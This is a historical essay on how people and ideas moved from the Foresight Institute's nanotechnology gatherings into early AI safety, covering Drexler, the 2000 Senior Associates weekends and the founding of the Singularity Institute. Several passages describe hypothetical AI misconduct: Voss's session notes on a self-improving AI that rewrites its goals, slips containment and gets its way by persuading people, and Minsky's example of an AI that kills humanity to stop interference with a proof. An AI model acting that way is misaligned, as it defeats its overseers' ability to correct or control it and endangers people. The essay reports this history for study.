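# How people and ideas moved from the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology circle into AI safety

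## The Foresight Institute and the groups around it

The Foresight Institute is a research nonprofit in San Francisco. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, and Christine Peterson, who has a degree in chemistry, founded it in 1986 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build objects by using tiny machines to place molecules in exact positions. Nobody has built those machines yet. Since its founding, Foresight has run conferences, prizes and private weekend gatherings about the technology, and some of the people who attended these events went on to work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, or to fund or criticize that work.

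AI safety, the field they entered, is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them pursue the goals their makers intended. Much of it concerns superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in almost every field. People in these circles also talked of the Singularity, a supposed point after which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future hard to foresee. The reasoning is that we predict what others will do partly by imagining ourselves in their place, which nobody can do for a mind much cleverer than their own. Expecting superintelligence doesn't require believing in a Singularity, and a person who looks forward to the Singularity may not think about safety at all.

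### Molecular nanotechnology and *Engines of Creation*

Ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk. A smith or a chemist moves trillions of them at once and relies on heat, pressure or random collision to put them roughly where they should go. Drexler proposed to handle them in small groups. A molecular machine would hold a reactive fragment at a chosen place and angle and bring it against the unfinished object, so that a chemical bond formed only there. In the Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, the opening chapter of their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit asked readers to imagine an automated factory with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, a million times smaller and faster than a real one, where a single loose molecule would count as pollution.

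The basic machine in Drexler's scheme was the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could build other things, including copies of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints a description of one. It is a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape that directs the arm's movements and tool changes. Conveyors bring energy and building material, and the arm adds the material piece by piece to the structure in front of it. The estimate of its speed is based on biology, where a fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules a second without a conveyor. Drexler thought assemblers were possible mainly because living cells are full of molecular machines. In a 1981 paper he proposed starting from those machines and redesigning proteins until they could position other molecules precisely.

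Most of what is now called nanotechnology is not atomically precise manufacturing. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy counted carbon nanotubes, DNA folded into shapes and scanning tunnelling microscopes as nanotechnology but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because none of them lets anyone make large objects in a programmable way. It associated the narrower phrase "molecular nanotechnology" with Drexler's 1986 book and with small, mobile assemblers, and said its understanding of the concept was very limited.

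Drexler (1986) brought the idea to the general public in *Engines of Creation*, which sold more than 100,000 copies and appeared in six other languages between 1992 and 2005. He began by observing that atoms arranged one way make sand and another way make computer chips, and that healthy and diseased tissue also differ in how their atoms are arranged. Whoever can arrange atoms at will can therefore make nearly anything. *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the Foresight Institute's own history, lists the expected benefits, including cheap goods made without pollution and cheap space travel. Machines would repair the body cell by cell, and people could put off ageing indefinitely.

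The book also discussed artificial intelligence. Placing atoms is of little use without knowing which arrangements are worth having, so Drexler expected machine intelligence to take over scientific inquiry and engineering design, though he left open whether such machines would ever be conscious. AI was therefore part of Foresight's programme from the start, but as a tool for nanotechnology and not yet as the main danger.

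He worried most about assemblers that could copy themselves. They might spread as microbes do and be much harder to kill, a danger called the "gray goo problem". He also feared accidents, an arms race, deliberate misuse and governments that would use the technology against their own people. He argued that a ban would not help, because commercial and military rivalry would drive development anyway and a local ban would only push the work underground or offshore. He preferred sealed laboratories for risky experiments, assemblers limited to making approved products, and open development by a large consortium, which would give rival states less reason to suspect one another of arming in secret. To settle technical disputes better, he proposed the "fact forum", a hearing with due process before an impartial and knowledgeable jury, and a hypertext publishing system in which readers could see whether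 someone had already refuted a claim.

Drexler later gave up the idea of a swarm of assemblers. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing does not need free-standing replicators, and that a "nanofactory" would be both more useful and safer. It would be about the size of a microwave oven and would turn industrial chemicals into finished goods. The Foresight Institute acknowledges that gray goo had also hurt the proposal's reception, because scientists did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible, and many declined to take the proposal seriously. As late as 1999, Merkle, by then a director of Foresight, was still defending self-replicating assemblers as the most likely route in MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld*. Anyone who came to a Foresight meeting in the 1990s would have heard the version of the proposal that included replicators.

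### From space colonies to Palo Alto

Drexler came to nanotechnology through his interest in space colonies. In September 1974 the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill published a plan for orbital colonies in *Physics Today*. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986) traces what became of the readers the article inspired. Drexler, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was already thinking along similar lines. He criticised a draft of the article, helped plan O'Neill's 1974 conference, and became O'Neill's first research assistant on space colonies.

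In August 1975 Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small technology firm in Tucson, Arizona, started the L5 Society to promote the plan. They named it after a point in the Earth–Moon system where a colony could hold its position, and Keith Henson set the society the goal of disbanding at a mass meeting in a space colony. It had 126 members that November. By 1981 it had 4,000, according to *Premature Prophets*, a review in Reason of historian W. Patrick McCray's *The Visioneers*. Michaud counted Drexler among the society's most active board members over the following decade.

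McCray treats the space and nanotechnology movements as responses to the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, in which the Club of Rome urged the world to settle for fewer people and less consumption. O'Neill's followers replied that there was room for growth in space. Drexler said the same of matter, and the shift from one idea to the other was smaller than it looks.

Drexler and Peterson, who were then married, moved from the East Coast and set up Foresight in Palo Alto, choosing Silicon Valley for its money and energy. James Bennett joined the first board. Some accounts list him as a third founder, though Foresight now names only Drexler and Peterson. Forty years later, Peterson is its interim president and Bennett is still a director. Early members came from the L5 Society, as Drexler had. Early supporters included Mitch Kapor, known for the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, and John Walker of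 the drafting software company Autodesk.

The institute held its first conference on nanotechnology in October 1989. An earthquake ten days earlier forced the organisers to move it from Stanford to a Palo Alto hotel, where 150 invited participants attended. Foresight Institute's *1989*, an anniversary account, describes some of the talks. A DuPont chemist presented a protein designed from scratch. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems asked what anyone could do with a trillion processors and said he found it hard to imagine. Merkle spoke on controlling self-replicating systems, and the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued for keeping research open instead of secret. According to MIT Technology Review, more than half of the talks were about policy, the theory of computation, social consequences or Drexler's own ideas, so laboratory chemistry was in the minority at what Foresight presents as the birth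 of a field.

The technical conferences grew more orthodox. About 300 people registered for the one in November 1998, more than 120 of them from universities or government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate gave the keynote. Foresight kept its wider interests for separate meetings open to its Senior Associates, supporters who made five-year pledges. According to the invitation to the 1997 gathering, the minimum pledge was $250 a year, and attendees paid another $95 at the door for food and other costs. The gathering lasted a weekend and was openly meant for making research, business and personal contacts.

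The agendas ranged beyond chemistry. In November 1995 the Senior Associates set out to get work done during the weekend, and their list included computer security, which the organisers thought important for the safe development of nanotechnology. In May 1999 Foresight advertised a "Group Genius" weekend of structured brainstorming for 200 people. The 1997 invitation named James Von Ehr, a software entrepreneur who founded Zyvex to build Drexler's assembler. He and another member also put up the money for a $250,000 prize for the first team to make a working nanoscale robot arm and a nanoscale computing device. Foresight announced the prize in 1996, and nobody had won it two decades later.

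The gatherings were off the record and closed to the press, so invitations and programmes have survived better than accounts of what people said to each other.

### Cryonicists, Extropians and programmers

In the 1990s Foresight's members also belonged to other groups, most conspicuously cryonics organisations. These freeze paying customers immediately after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* that if machines could one day repair cells molecule by molecule, the damage done by disease and freezing might be reversible, so it made sense to preserve the dying now. Merkle was a director of the cryonics organisation Alcor, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board. At the 1998 conference Drexler told an audience that included many professional researchers that the absence of cryonics from American health policy was a "national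 disgrace". MIT Technology Review judged that this sort of thing had damaged Foresight's reputation among mainstream scientists and may have lost it allies.

Programmers were easier to win over than chemists. Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, explained that his colleagues were comfortable with self-replicating assemblers because "You can do it on a computer." An assembler that follows a tape of instructions and copies itself is much like a program. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides thought that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, shrunk as real expertise in nanofabrication grew. This split partly explains why people who thought in software were over-represented at Foresight's private weekends. They would find it natural to think about AI next.

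The Extropians were a transhumanist group and mailing list of the 1990s. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to pass beyond the biological limits of body and mind, and the Extropians also favoured life extension, markets and rapid technological progress. Robin Hanson, who joined the movement and later became known for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, described it to Keach Hagey for *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Sam Altman. Marginal Revolution's *That was then, this is now, Robin Hanson edition* reprints the passage. Hanson remembered parties on several floors of big houses in Palo Alto, full of interesting ideas, where the guests thought they saw where the future was going while others did not get it. His wife found them a little weird. This is one man's memory decades later, but it places the Extropians in Palo Alto, where Foresight had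 its office.

They also shared Foresight's political leanings. Drexler had admired the free-market writers F. A. Hayek and Robert Nozick since he was a student, and in 1987 the anarchist David Friedman spoke at a conference of the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group. Reason found a libertarian streak in both the space and nanotechnology movements, though it is a libertarian magazine and may have been quick to notice one.

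### Documented links and resemblances

At the end of *The Visioneers*, McCray suggests that modern transhumanism and the idea of the Singularity arose from O'Neill's and Drexler's shared belief that no limit in space or matter could hold back human progress. He may be right, but his claim is hard to check because nearly everyone in these groups held similar beliefs and had read many of the same books. From here on, a documented link means a narrower kind of connection, one recorded through attendance at the same event, a transfer of money, a job or formal post, co-authorship, or a citation.

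*Christine L. Peterson*, the Foresight Institute's online biography of one of its founders, lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, among the organisations she advises. The listing does not show what advice she gave or whether anyone took it.

The direction in which an idea moved is also easy to get wrong. In May 2000 Foresight opened a weblog, Nanodot, and its first post announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a paper on how to build an AI that can understand and rewrite its own code. The post proves that someone at Foresight knew of this work by then and thought it worth telling the members. It is evidence that an idea about AI reached nanotechnologists, not that ideas moved the other way. Attendance at the same event is even weaker evidence, since two people can attend without ever speaking.

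Resemblance is the weakest evidence that one idea came from another, because both may come from a third source. In both gray goo and runaway AI, a machine multiplies or improves itself until its makers lose control, and competition keeps anyone from stopping in time. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Merkle, cites writers in every decade from the 1910s onward who feared that self-replicating machines or "machine life" might get out of hand. Somebody worrying about AI in 1995 could have drawn on eighty years of such warnings without relying on Drexler. Transhumanism has old roots too. In 1929 the Irish scientist J. D. Bernal was writing about new molecular materials, free colonies away from Earth and deliberate interference with the human body.

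It is disputed whether Drexler got even his own idea from Richard Feynman. In 1959 Feynman, a physicist, proposed manoeuvring things atom by atom, and Foresight Institute presents Drexler's 1981 paper as a path to carrying out Feynman's vision. According to Reason, McCray thinks Feynman's proposal had largely been forgotten by then and Drexler came to the idea independently. The two proposals would look the same either way, so settling the question would take a letter, a reading list or a dated footnote.

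## The two Foresight gatherings of 2000

In 2000 Foresight held gatherings for its Senior Associates in May and September, and the organisers explicitly put artificial intelligence on both agendas. Several people on the programmes later became prominent in the debate over dangerous AI, as researchers, donors or sceptics. The surviving records include the programmes, the invitations, a page of photographs and some frank messages that attendees sent to the Extropians' mailing list.

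### "Confronting Singularity"

The May gathering ran from the 19th to the 21st in Palo Alto, and Foresight expected 200 people. The invitation, Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), rejected the view that projections are useless past the Singularity. The organisers wanted participants to work out what anyone could know about that future and then influence it early.

John Grigg (2000), in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*, forwarded the invitation to the Extropians, adding that he lived in Alaska and could not afford to go. Foresight hoped to influence who got nanotechnology first, who would own the resources of space, which entities would have "human rights" and whether nations could avoid a war fought with nanotechnology. AI was the last of the nine topics listed at the top of the invitation.

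Foresight replaced lectures for the weekend with parallel sessions for 10, 25 or 80 participants, and people chose which to attend. Each group had to produce something, even if only a clear statement of a disagreement it couldn't settle. A team called the Assembler typed up the results and gave them to a reviewer called the Brain, who decided which later groups should have them. Those groups began by criticising what they received. The organisers had already scheduled more than a hundred groups when Foresight published its description of the process.

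The organisers gave most sessions a "catalyst", apparently someone well known who would start the discussion, or a "memetic engineer", and sometimes both. The memetic engineers were volunteers who gathered a group's reading and exercises, kept a record of the discussion and handed in the result. Peter Voss and Nick Bostrom were two of them.

### Run-away AI and inherently safe nanotechnology

Voss, an entrepreneur who hoped to build general-purpose AI, led the session "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI". His notes for it appear in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering "Confronting Singularity"* (2000), an expanded list of topics that participants could read in advance. He asked the group to assume that an AI with human-level intelligence, understanding and self-awareness was possible, and that it would probably arrive within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident.

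The danger was that such an AI could redesign itself much better than its makers could. It could therefore raise its intelligence, use the gain to raise it again, and reprogram its "primary goal system", the part that determines what it is trying to achieve. Voss found it hard to see how people could contain, control or outsmart it. The AI wouldn't need force, since it might get its way by persuading people.

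Voss had more or less given up on control, so he asked whether anyone could predict or guide the AI's goals. He thought philosophy and psychology offered the best approach. He asked how far people could take the AI's perspective and work out what morality a rational mind would develop, how its environment would affect its view of the world and of humans in particular, and whether motivations embedded deep in the AI, something like emotions, would end up directing the goals it set.

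If reason leads any clever enough mind to a decent morality, the problem shrinks as the AI improves. Bostrom later argued instead that almost any final goal can go with almost any degree of intelligence. If an AI's morality depends on its built-in motivations, its makers need to get them right before it grows powerful. But Voss assumed that an AI could reprogram its goals, so it might discard the good ones. The usual reply, which came later and isn't in Voss's notes, is that an AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has, much as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

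He was also scheduled to help with a session on uploading, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer. The session was titled "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em", but according to its notes, joining them probably wouldn't work. AI looked much easier to achieve than uploading and so would come first, and designing a workable upload might itself take superhuman intelligence. Adding AI to living brains wouldn't help for long either, because machines not "shackled to a human brain" would soon pull ahead. People would then have to beat the machines, unless the machines turned out to be benign or obedient.

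Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), was responsible for the session called "Robotics", which was actually about machine intelligence. Its notes began with hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated from the processing capacity of the retina that matching a brain would take about 10^14 operations a second, while others said 10^17 or more. Nanotechnology would easily exceed either figure. The following year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught AI theorist, gave Drexler's numbers in *Creating Friendly AI*: a one-kilogram mechanical nanocomputer with 10^12 processors, each executing 10^9 instructions a second, would execute 10^21 in all, ten thousand times the higher estimate for the brain.

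The proposed route to the software also used nanotechnology, this time to scan or measure a living brain in enough detail for programmers to copy its methods. Bostrom's group then considered a question that Voss had treated as settled: whether an AI that could enhance itself would run away to superintelligence, or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last, keeping progress slow. The route to AI in these notes relies on molecular nanotechnology for both hardware and software, which probably reflects the audience's interest in the field. The AI systems of the 2020s needed neither nanocomputers nor brain scans.

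Ralph Merkle had a session on inherently safe nanotechnology, "Safe Nanotech Systems through 'Technical Fixes'". His main fix was the "broadcast architecture". Unlike Drexler's early assembler, which followed a tape, machines in a broadcast design carry no complete instructions of their own. They act on signals from an outside computer, so they stop when the signal does. Merkle thought that this and similar methods could effectively rule out an accidental gray goo. He thought people who feared assemblers were picturing bacteria.

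Merkle's remedy doesn't carry over to Voss's problem. It works because an assembler isn't intelligent enough to supply what its designers left out. An AI of the kind Voss described could redesign itself to add the missing part, or persuade someone to add it. The remedy also doesn't stop anyone who wants to build a dangerous machine, as Merkle accepted. He expected that defending against nanotechnology-based weapons would require active countermeasures, also built with nanotechnology and ready in advance. He advised continuing research and doing some focused analysis of weapons and defences, perhaps not all of it in public.

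Other sessions on the list also touched on AI. J. Storrs Hall had one on whether people could build ethical machines, and the economist Robin Hanson had one on whether economic growth might suddenly speed up. For a session on trust, the organisers asked whether anyone debugging a human-level AI should take the Hippocratic Oath.

### Who came in May

A list like this shows whom Foresight wanted in the room and which questions it thought worth an hour. It also shows that by May 2000 somebody had written down, for a nanotechnology meeting, the argument that a self-improving AI might escape control. It is much weaker evidence of who attended, since Foresight had marked more than two dozen of the names "tentative", and it can't show that anyone changed their mind.

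The organisers had pencilled in Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as catalyst for both Bostrom's session and the one on uploading, and had advertised him by name. According to a participant, neither he nor the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil came. Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), a page of captioned photographs, is better evidence that the people in it attended. The captions name fifteen, including Drexler, Merkle, Peterson, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, and Chris Hibbert, who worked with Hanson on betting markets. Voss and Bostrom don't appear, which proves little because Foresight had expected 200 people.

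Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems attended. A month earlier, in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Foresight planned its longest sessions to discuss whether society should embrace new technologies or "relinquish" some of them. The organisers had also been working on voluntary guidelines for safe nanotechnology, and were still debating whether to publish them when Joy's article drew publicity.

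These arguments were also going on outside Foresight. In *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, sent in late March, Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded a notice from Peterson that Merkle would take part in a Stanford symposium on machine intelligence with Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec.

The organisers hoped to leave on Sunday night with an action plan that included goals, dates and commitments. The AI groups' conclusions are harder to establish than the topics they were asked to discuss. Foresight Institute had modelled this gathering on one in 1999, and it kept the complete results of that earlier gathering on a password-protected site for Senior Associates.

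Brian Atkins, who helped found Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute that year, attended and posted a review to the Extropians mailing list five days after the weekend ended. In *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, Atkins (2000) thought the gathering was great for meeting people and finding money, but he learned little. Most participants seemed to him less well informed than he was, or than others on the mailing list. He found the group discussions noisy and chaotic, and they seldom reached anything he hadn't seen before. He had expected people who looked forward to rapid change to want more than "a simple star trekian future", but he met very few who wanted to hurry the Singularity along. He also got the impression that Foresight meant to stay focused on nanotechnology and not pursue other routes to the Singularity.

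The sponsor was Technanogy, a nanotechnology incubator with money from Ted Waitt of Gateway computers. Its first project was a fine aluminium powder for rocket fuel. According to Atkins, the company hoped for cheap trips to orbit but was starting with Stinger missiles and other conventional weapons. The weekend's programme also included a session on controlling nanoweapons.

Atkins is a single witness, and he judged Foresight by how much it shared his enthusiasm. Still, his observation about the guests agrees with the invitation, in which the organisers talked about steering new technologies and preventing their abuse. Atkins wanted speed and didn't mention the risks of AI.

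Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, replied the same night that he had expected as much. He also objected to the price and thought the money would be better spent on the right books. The Foresight Institute charged $395 to $595 for the weekend, depending on how early people registered.

### Cryonics in the room

Foresight didn't hold a session on cryonics in May, but the subject came up in several ways. Merkle, the Alcor director, was listed for two sessions and tentatively for a third. Voss was one of the leaders of a session called "Life Extension: Let's not be the last generation to die". Part of it was about fairness, since the first treatments for ageing might go to the richest 1 percent long before most people could afford them. The rest was practical. The notes invited people "serious about life extension" to go through everything that might kill them,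 and the remedies listed included diet, exercise, choosing a safer place to live and "effective cryonics preparations".

The reading for the gathering also included a story about people revived from cryonic suspension by nanotechnology. Fred Chamberlain announced that Alcor had posted it on Foresight Institute's *Name This Server!*, a page of news items from the days before the gathering. The story was a reprint from 1988 and one of the early ones inspired by *Engines of Creation*. Chamberlain and his wife Linda had founded Alcor, as Alcor's *Cryonics Magazine* (2000) records. He had asked several likely guests for comments and had so far received a flurry of email about the difference between virtual reality and cyberspace.

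People who expected nanomachines to repair them had an unusual reason to think hard about distant technology. For cryonics to work, freezing has to preserve whatever in the brain makes someone the person they are, the organisation has to stay solvent for decades or possibly centuries, somebody has to build the repair machines, and whoever is in charge by then has to want to revive strangers. Most people can shrug off predictions about the next century because they'll be dead, but cryonicists plan to be revived, so a catastrophe in 2090 or an AI that would not revive them would affect them personally.

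The same stake can also distort judgment, because people who need a technology to save them have a motive to believe it's coming. The connection between cryonics and concern about AI is an inference from what cryonics requires. The direct evidence is thinner, consisting of one list that links some of the same people, above all Voss, to both subjects.

### September: Yudkowsky and Minsky

The second gathering, from 8 to 10 September, went back to talks, though the organisers tried to reserve at least half of the time for discussion. The institute invited 150 people this time (Foresight Institute, 2000). The last goal on its list was to prevent the abuse of powerful technologies, on the ground that without this "we lose all the rest". Machine intelligence was now second, after nanotechnology, on its list of nine new tools on the horizon. The order had changed since May, though it may mean nothing.

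Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000) gives the plan for Sunday, under a warning that everything might change.

| Time | Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Vernor Vinge, science-fiction writer | The Singularity |
| 9:45 | Doug Mulhall | Healing the environment with nanotechnology |
| 10:30 | Neil Jacobstein | Preventing accidents and abuse of nanotechnology |
| 11:15 | Robert Grudin, philosopher | "The Art of Honesty" |
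| 1:30 | Peter Thiel, cofounder of PayPal | Freeing money from its constraints |
| 2:15 | Jim McCoy | Mojo Nation, a system for trading files |
| 3:00 | John Smart | Why to take the Singularity seriously now |
| 3:45 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | How to get machine intelligence sooner |
| 4:30 | Marvin Minsky ("probable") | The state of AI |

Vinge was the main attraction. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), his paper for a NASA symposium, was the best-known statement of the idea of the Singularity and predicted a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. His private seminar on the Friday, for ten people at $80 each, was full four weeks ahead.

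The programme lists Thiel, who later donated to Yudkowsky's institute, as speaking about two hours before Yudkowsky. It doesn't show whether either man heard the other's talk.

Yudkowsky was twenty, and the organisers introduced him as coming from "the new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence". They presented him as someone with a plan to make machine intelligence happen sooner, because he thought the world needed it right now, rather than as someone with a warning. The following year, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he gave nanotechnology as the reason for the hurry. He thought accidental gray goo was fairly easy to prevent and worried more about weapons, because people tend to build weapons and use them on each other. He called nanotechnology "the 'deadline' for AI" and argued that AI should come first, because a well-disposed AI would do more to help people survive nanotechnology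 than nanotechnology would do to help them build such an AI. He also cited Robert Freitas's analysis of gray goo, which Foresight had asked its May guests to read before they came, and called it overly optimistic.

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable. His September talk touched on the idea, and Minsky spoke next. In October Atkins told the Extropians that Minsky must be thinking about such issues, since he had attended the talk. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, answered that Minsky hadn't got very far. He recalled Minsky saying roughly that an AI asked to prove the Goldbach conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, might wipe out humanity so that nobody could interfere with its work. Yudkowsky called this an elementary mistake about goals. He had seen no sign that Minsky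 picked up anything from his talk, and had written Minsky off unless something new turned up.

Yudkowsky left out how the conversation had ended. By February 2001 rumours of a clash were affecting people who were thinking of inviting him to speak, and he gave a longer account in *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2001). During the discussion after Minsky's talk, he had gone to the microphone to reply to the example. Minsky interrupted to say he didn't believe anyone could really define Friendliness. Yudkowsky promised to come to that, and Minsky then said something like "Get this person away from the microphone." Peterson came over and asked Yudkowsky to come away. Yudkowsky felt insulted and, he admitted, pretty deeply hurt.

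Both accounts are Yudkowsky's, and he wrote the second to protect his reputation. In a follow-up that evening, *Re: Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2001) thanked others on the list for confirming it. Minsky had standing at Foresight, having supervised Drexler's doctorate and written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. In a message under the same title, Spike Jones (2001) remembered Minsky telling an early Foresight conference, around 1990, that the Sun's gravity must always be stronger than the pressure of its light on a solar sail, however thin the sail. Jones knew this was wrong and was standing next to Drexler, who had worked on solar sails, but neither of them spoke up.

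The two accounts also differ on what Minsky said. In the October version, the problem was the Goldbach conjecture, and the AI killed people to stop them from interfering. In the February version, it was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that stayed open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026, and the AI converted the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute. These are separate arguments, since the first AI protects its task from people and the second uses them as raw material. Writers on AI safety now treat both as steps that AIs with very different final goals would have reason to take. Minsky may have made both points, or Yudkowsky may have merged Minsky's example with somebody else's.

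By June 2001 Yudkowsky had a full answer in *Creating Friendly AI*. He described the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" as a subgoal stomping on a supergoal, in which a step towards a goal destroys the goal itself. A Friendly AI would prove the hypothesis to satisfy the person who asked for the proof, so killing that person would defeat the purpose. He compared the mistake to putting on shoes before socks. He thought an AI might still make it by not looking far enough ahead, but a simple check on how much matter a plan would affect could flag the danger, and an AI able to rebuild the solar system should be clever enough to notice that doing so would kill everyone. He also expected many smaller mistakes of the same type to show up in the laboratory first.

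The catastrophe could also happen if someone made the proof the AI's final goal, with no person behind the request. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity". But a few pages later he listed turning all available matter into computronium as something that AIs with many different goals would tend to do, and he called this the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligence is Friendly. So despite his tone, he agreed that an AI with the wrong goal would behave as Minsky feared. They disagreed about how likely anyone was to build one, and Yudkowsky's case depended on the demanding assumption that the builders would understand their own goals well enough to pass them on with the context attached.

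Minsky's example remained in use after the quarrel. Yudkowsky credited him with it, "as I recall", in the glossary of the same work, and the entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, still lists Minsky as "possibly" its source. Bostrom's better-known story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, published in 2003, has the same structure. The resemblance doesn't establish that Bostrom took the idea from Minsky, and by then versions of it were circulating on the Extropians' list, which Yudkowsky also used.

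### From gatherings to Vision Weekends

Bostrom returned as a speaker in April 2001, within a year of taking notes for a group. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015) records his talk at the Senior Associates gathering, subtitled "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". He used the four nouns as headings in a 2002 paper on the subject that made his name, existential risks, which are disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

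Foresight still uses the same format for its annual conference, now called "Vision Weekends", and its website files the May 2000 invitation under that name. Recent editions have run over two weekends in two countries, with sessions on biotechnology, neurotechnology, computing and space as well as nanotechnology.

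## The Singularity Institute and its SL4 mailing list

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a member of Foresight before he had his own institute. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, sent shortly after midnight on 18 May 2000, the day before the May gathering opened, Yudkowsky (2000) told the Extropians that he had finished a paper on how to build an AI that improves itself. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived", he wrote, adding that he would take the paper to Foresight if he could print it. He signed as a member of the Extropy Institute, the Extropians' organisation, and as "Senior Associate, Foresight Institute". Foresight's website gave him the same title.

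That summer he helped found an organisation to build such an AI as soon as possible. About three years later, he had concluded that the AI would not be good unless somebody worked out how to make it good.

### A plan to outrun nanotechnology

In September 1999, Yudkowsky asked the Extropians how the Extropy and Foresight Institutes had started (*History of ExI and Foresight?*, 1999). He wanted to know how big the first group was, who funded them, what the volunteers did and what was in their charters. He said he was sure they could guess why he was asking. Foresight was therefore one of two organisations he looked to as a model, though the message doesn't show what he took from it.

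Four months later, Yudkowsky (2000) set out a strategy in *The Plan to Singularity*. He urged, as he would again in 2001, that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. He set 2010 as the target but would have preferred 2005. He called these dates deadlines rather than forecasts, since nanotechnology might also turn out to be slow. The longest part of the plan, according to the sizes he listed in its announcement, was "If nanotech comes first".

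Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, his term for an AI designed to understand and rewrite its own code. It could start out less intelligent than a person. It would redesign itself to be slightly smarter, use that gain to make a better redesign, and continue past the human level. He gave Douglas Lenat's Eurisko as the best existing example. Eurisko was a program that had found things in game-playing and chip design that no human had found.

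He thought the job was too big for one team. Volunteers would write the core program in the open, as they had written Linux. Companies would use early versions to find bugs and cut the cost of software, and their money and computers would speed up the work. The finished program would run on rented supercomputers. A nonprofit institute would pay for the first prototype and, he hoped, attract Silicon Valley millionaires.

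His politics were Extropian. He wrote that the safest path needed rich supporters, no interference from politicians and no fad television programmes about the Singularity. If a government did regulate AI, he thought supporters should fight or evade the rules, and the programmers might have to move to Australia or even China. He conceded that such a quiet path was probably impossible.

The May paper was a new, 180-kilobyte version of *Coding A Transhuman AI*, which Yudkowsky had posted half-finished in 1998. His summary for Foresight's readers, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, promised a design for a general intelligence as well as for one that rewrites itself. The paper's most distinctive idea was the "codic cortex", a sense for computer code that Yudkowsky proposed to build into the AI. People see well because the visual cortex assembles edges into shapes and shapes into objects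 before they think about any of it, but they have no equivalent for code. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* quotes him comparing a human programmer to a blind painter putting down one pixel at a time.

Yudkowsky meant the comparison with vision to be exact. In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), he explained that the module would notice small features of a program, then larger ones made of those, while other parts of the mind did the planning and decided what to write. An AI with this sense would program better than its makers and could improve its own code, which would start the loop of self-improvement. The capable programming systems that arrived in the 2020s instead learned from enormous quantities of text and code, without a hand-designed sense of this kind.

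Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. A note Yudkowsky added to the plan gives only the month, and later accounts give either the 22nd or the 27th. In the same note, he dropped much of the plan. He now thought a seed AI might take fewer resources, so a private team could build it in three stages, and the institute no longer intended to develop it as open source. That September, when someone on the Extropians' list wondered whether they were exercising a belief system, he replied, "We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins quoted the line approvingly and signed as the institute's director.

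In April 2001 the Singularity Institute obtained tax-exempt status, which Yudkowsky announced to the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001). Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a longer notice for Foresight's members, described the new charity's long-term purpose as building and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. It also reminded readers to come to the Singularity session at that weekend's gathering. The Singularity Institute's first software project was more modest. In July it began work on Flare, a programming language from the plan, and it cancelled the project in 2003.

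### Shock Level 4

The SL4 mailing list was older than the institute. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the name the institute took in 2013, dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky had already introduced a similar list in *Singularitarians* (1999), for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. He called the Extropians' list its original parent and reported the complaint that Extropians didn't talk enough about what to do now.

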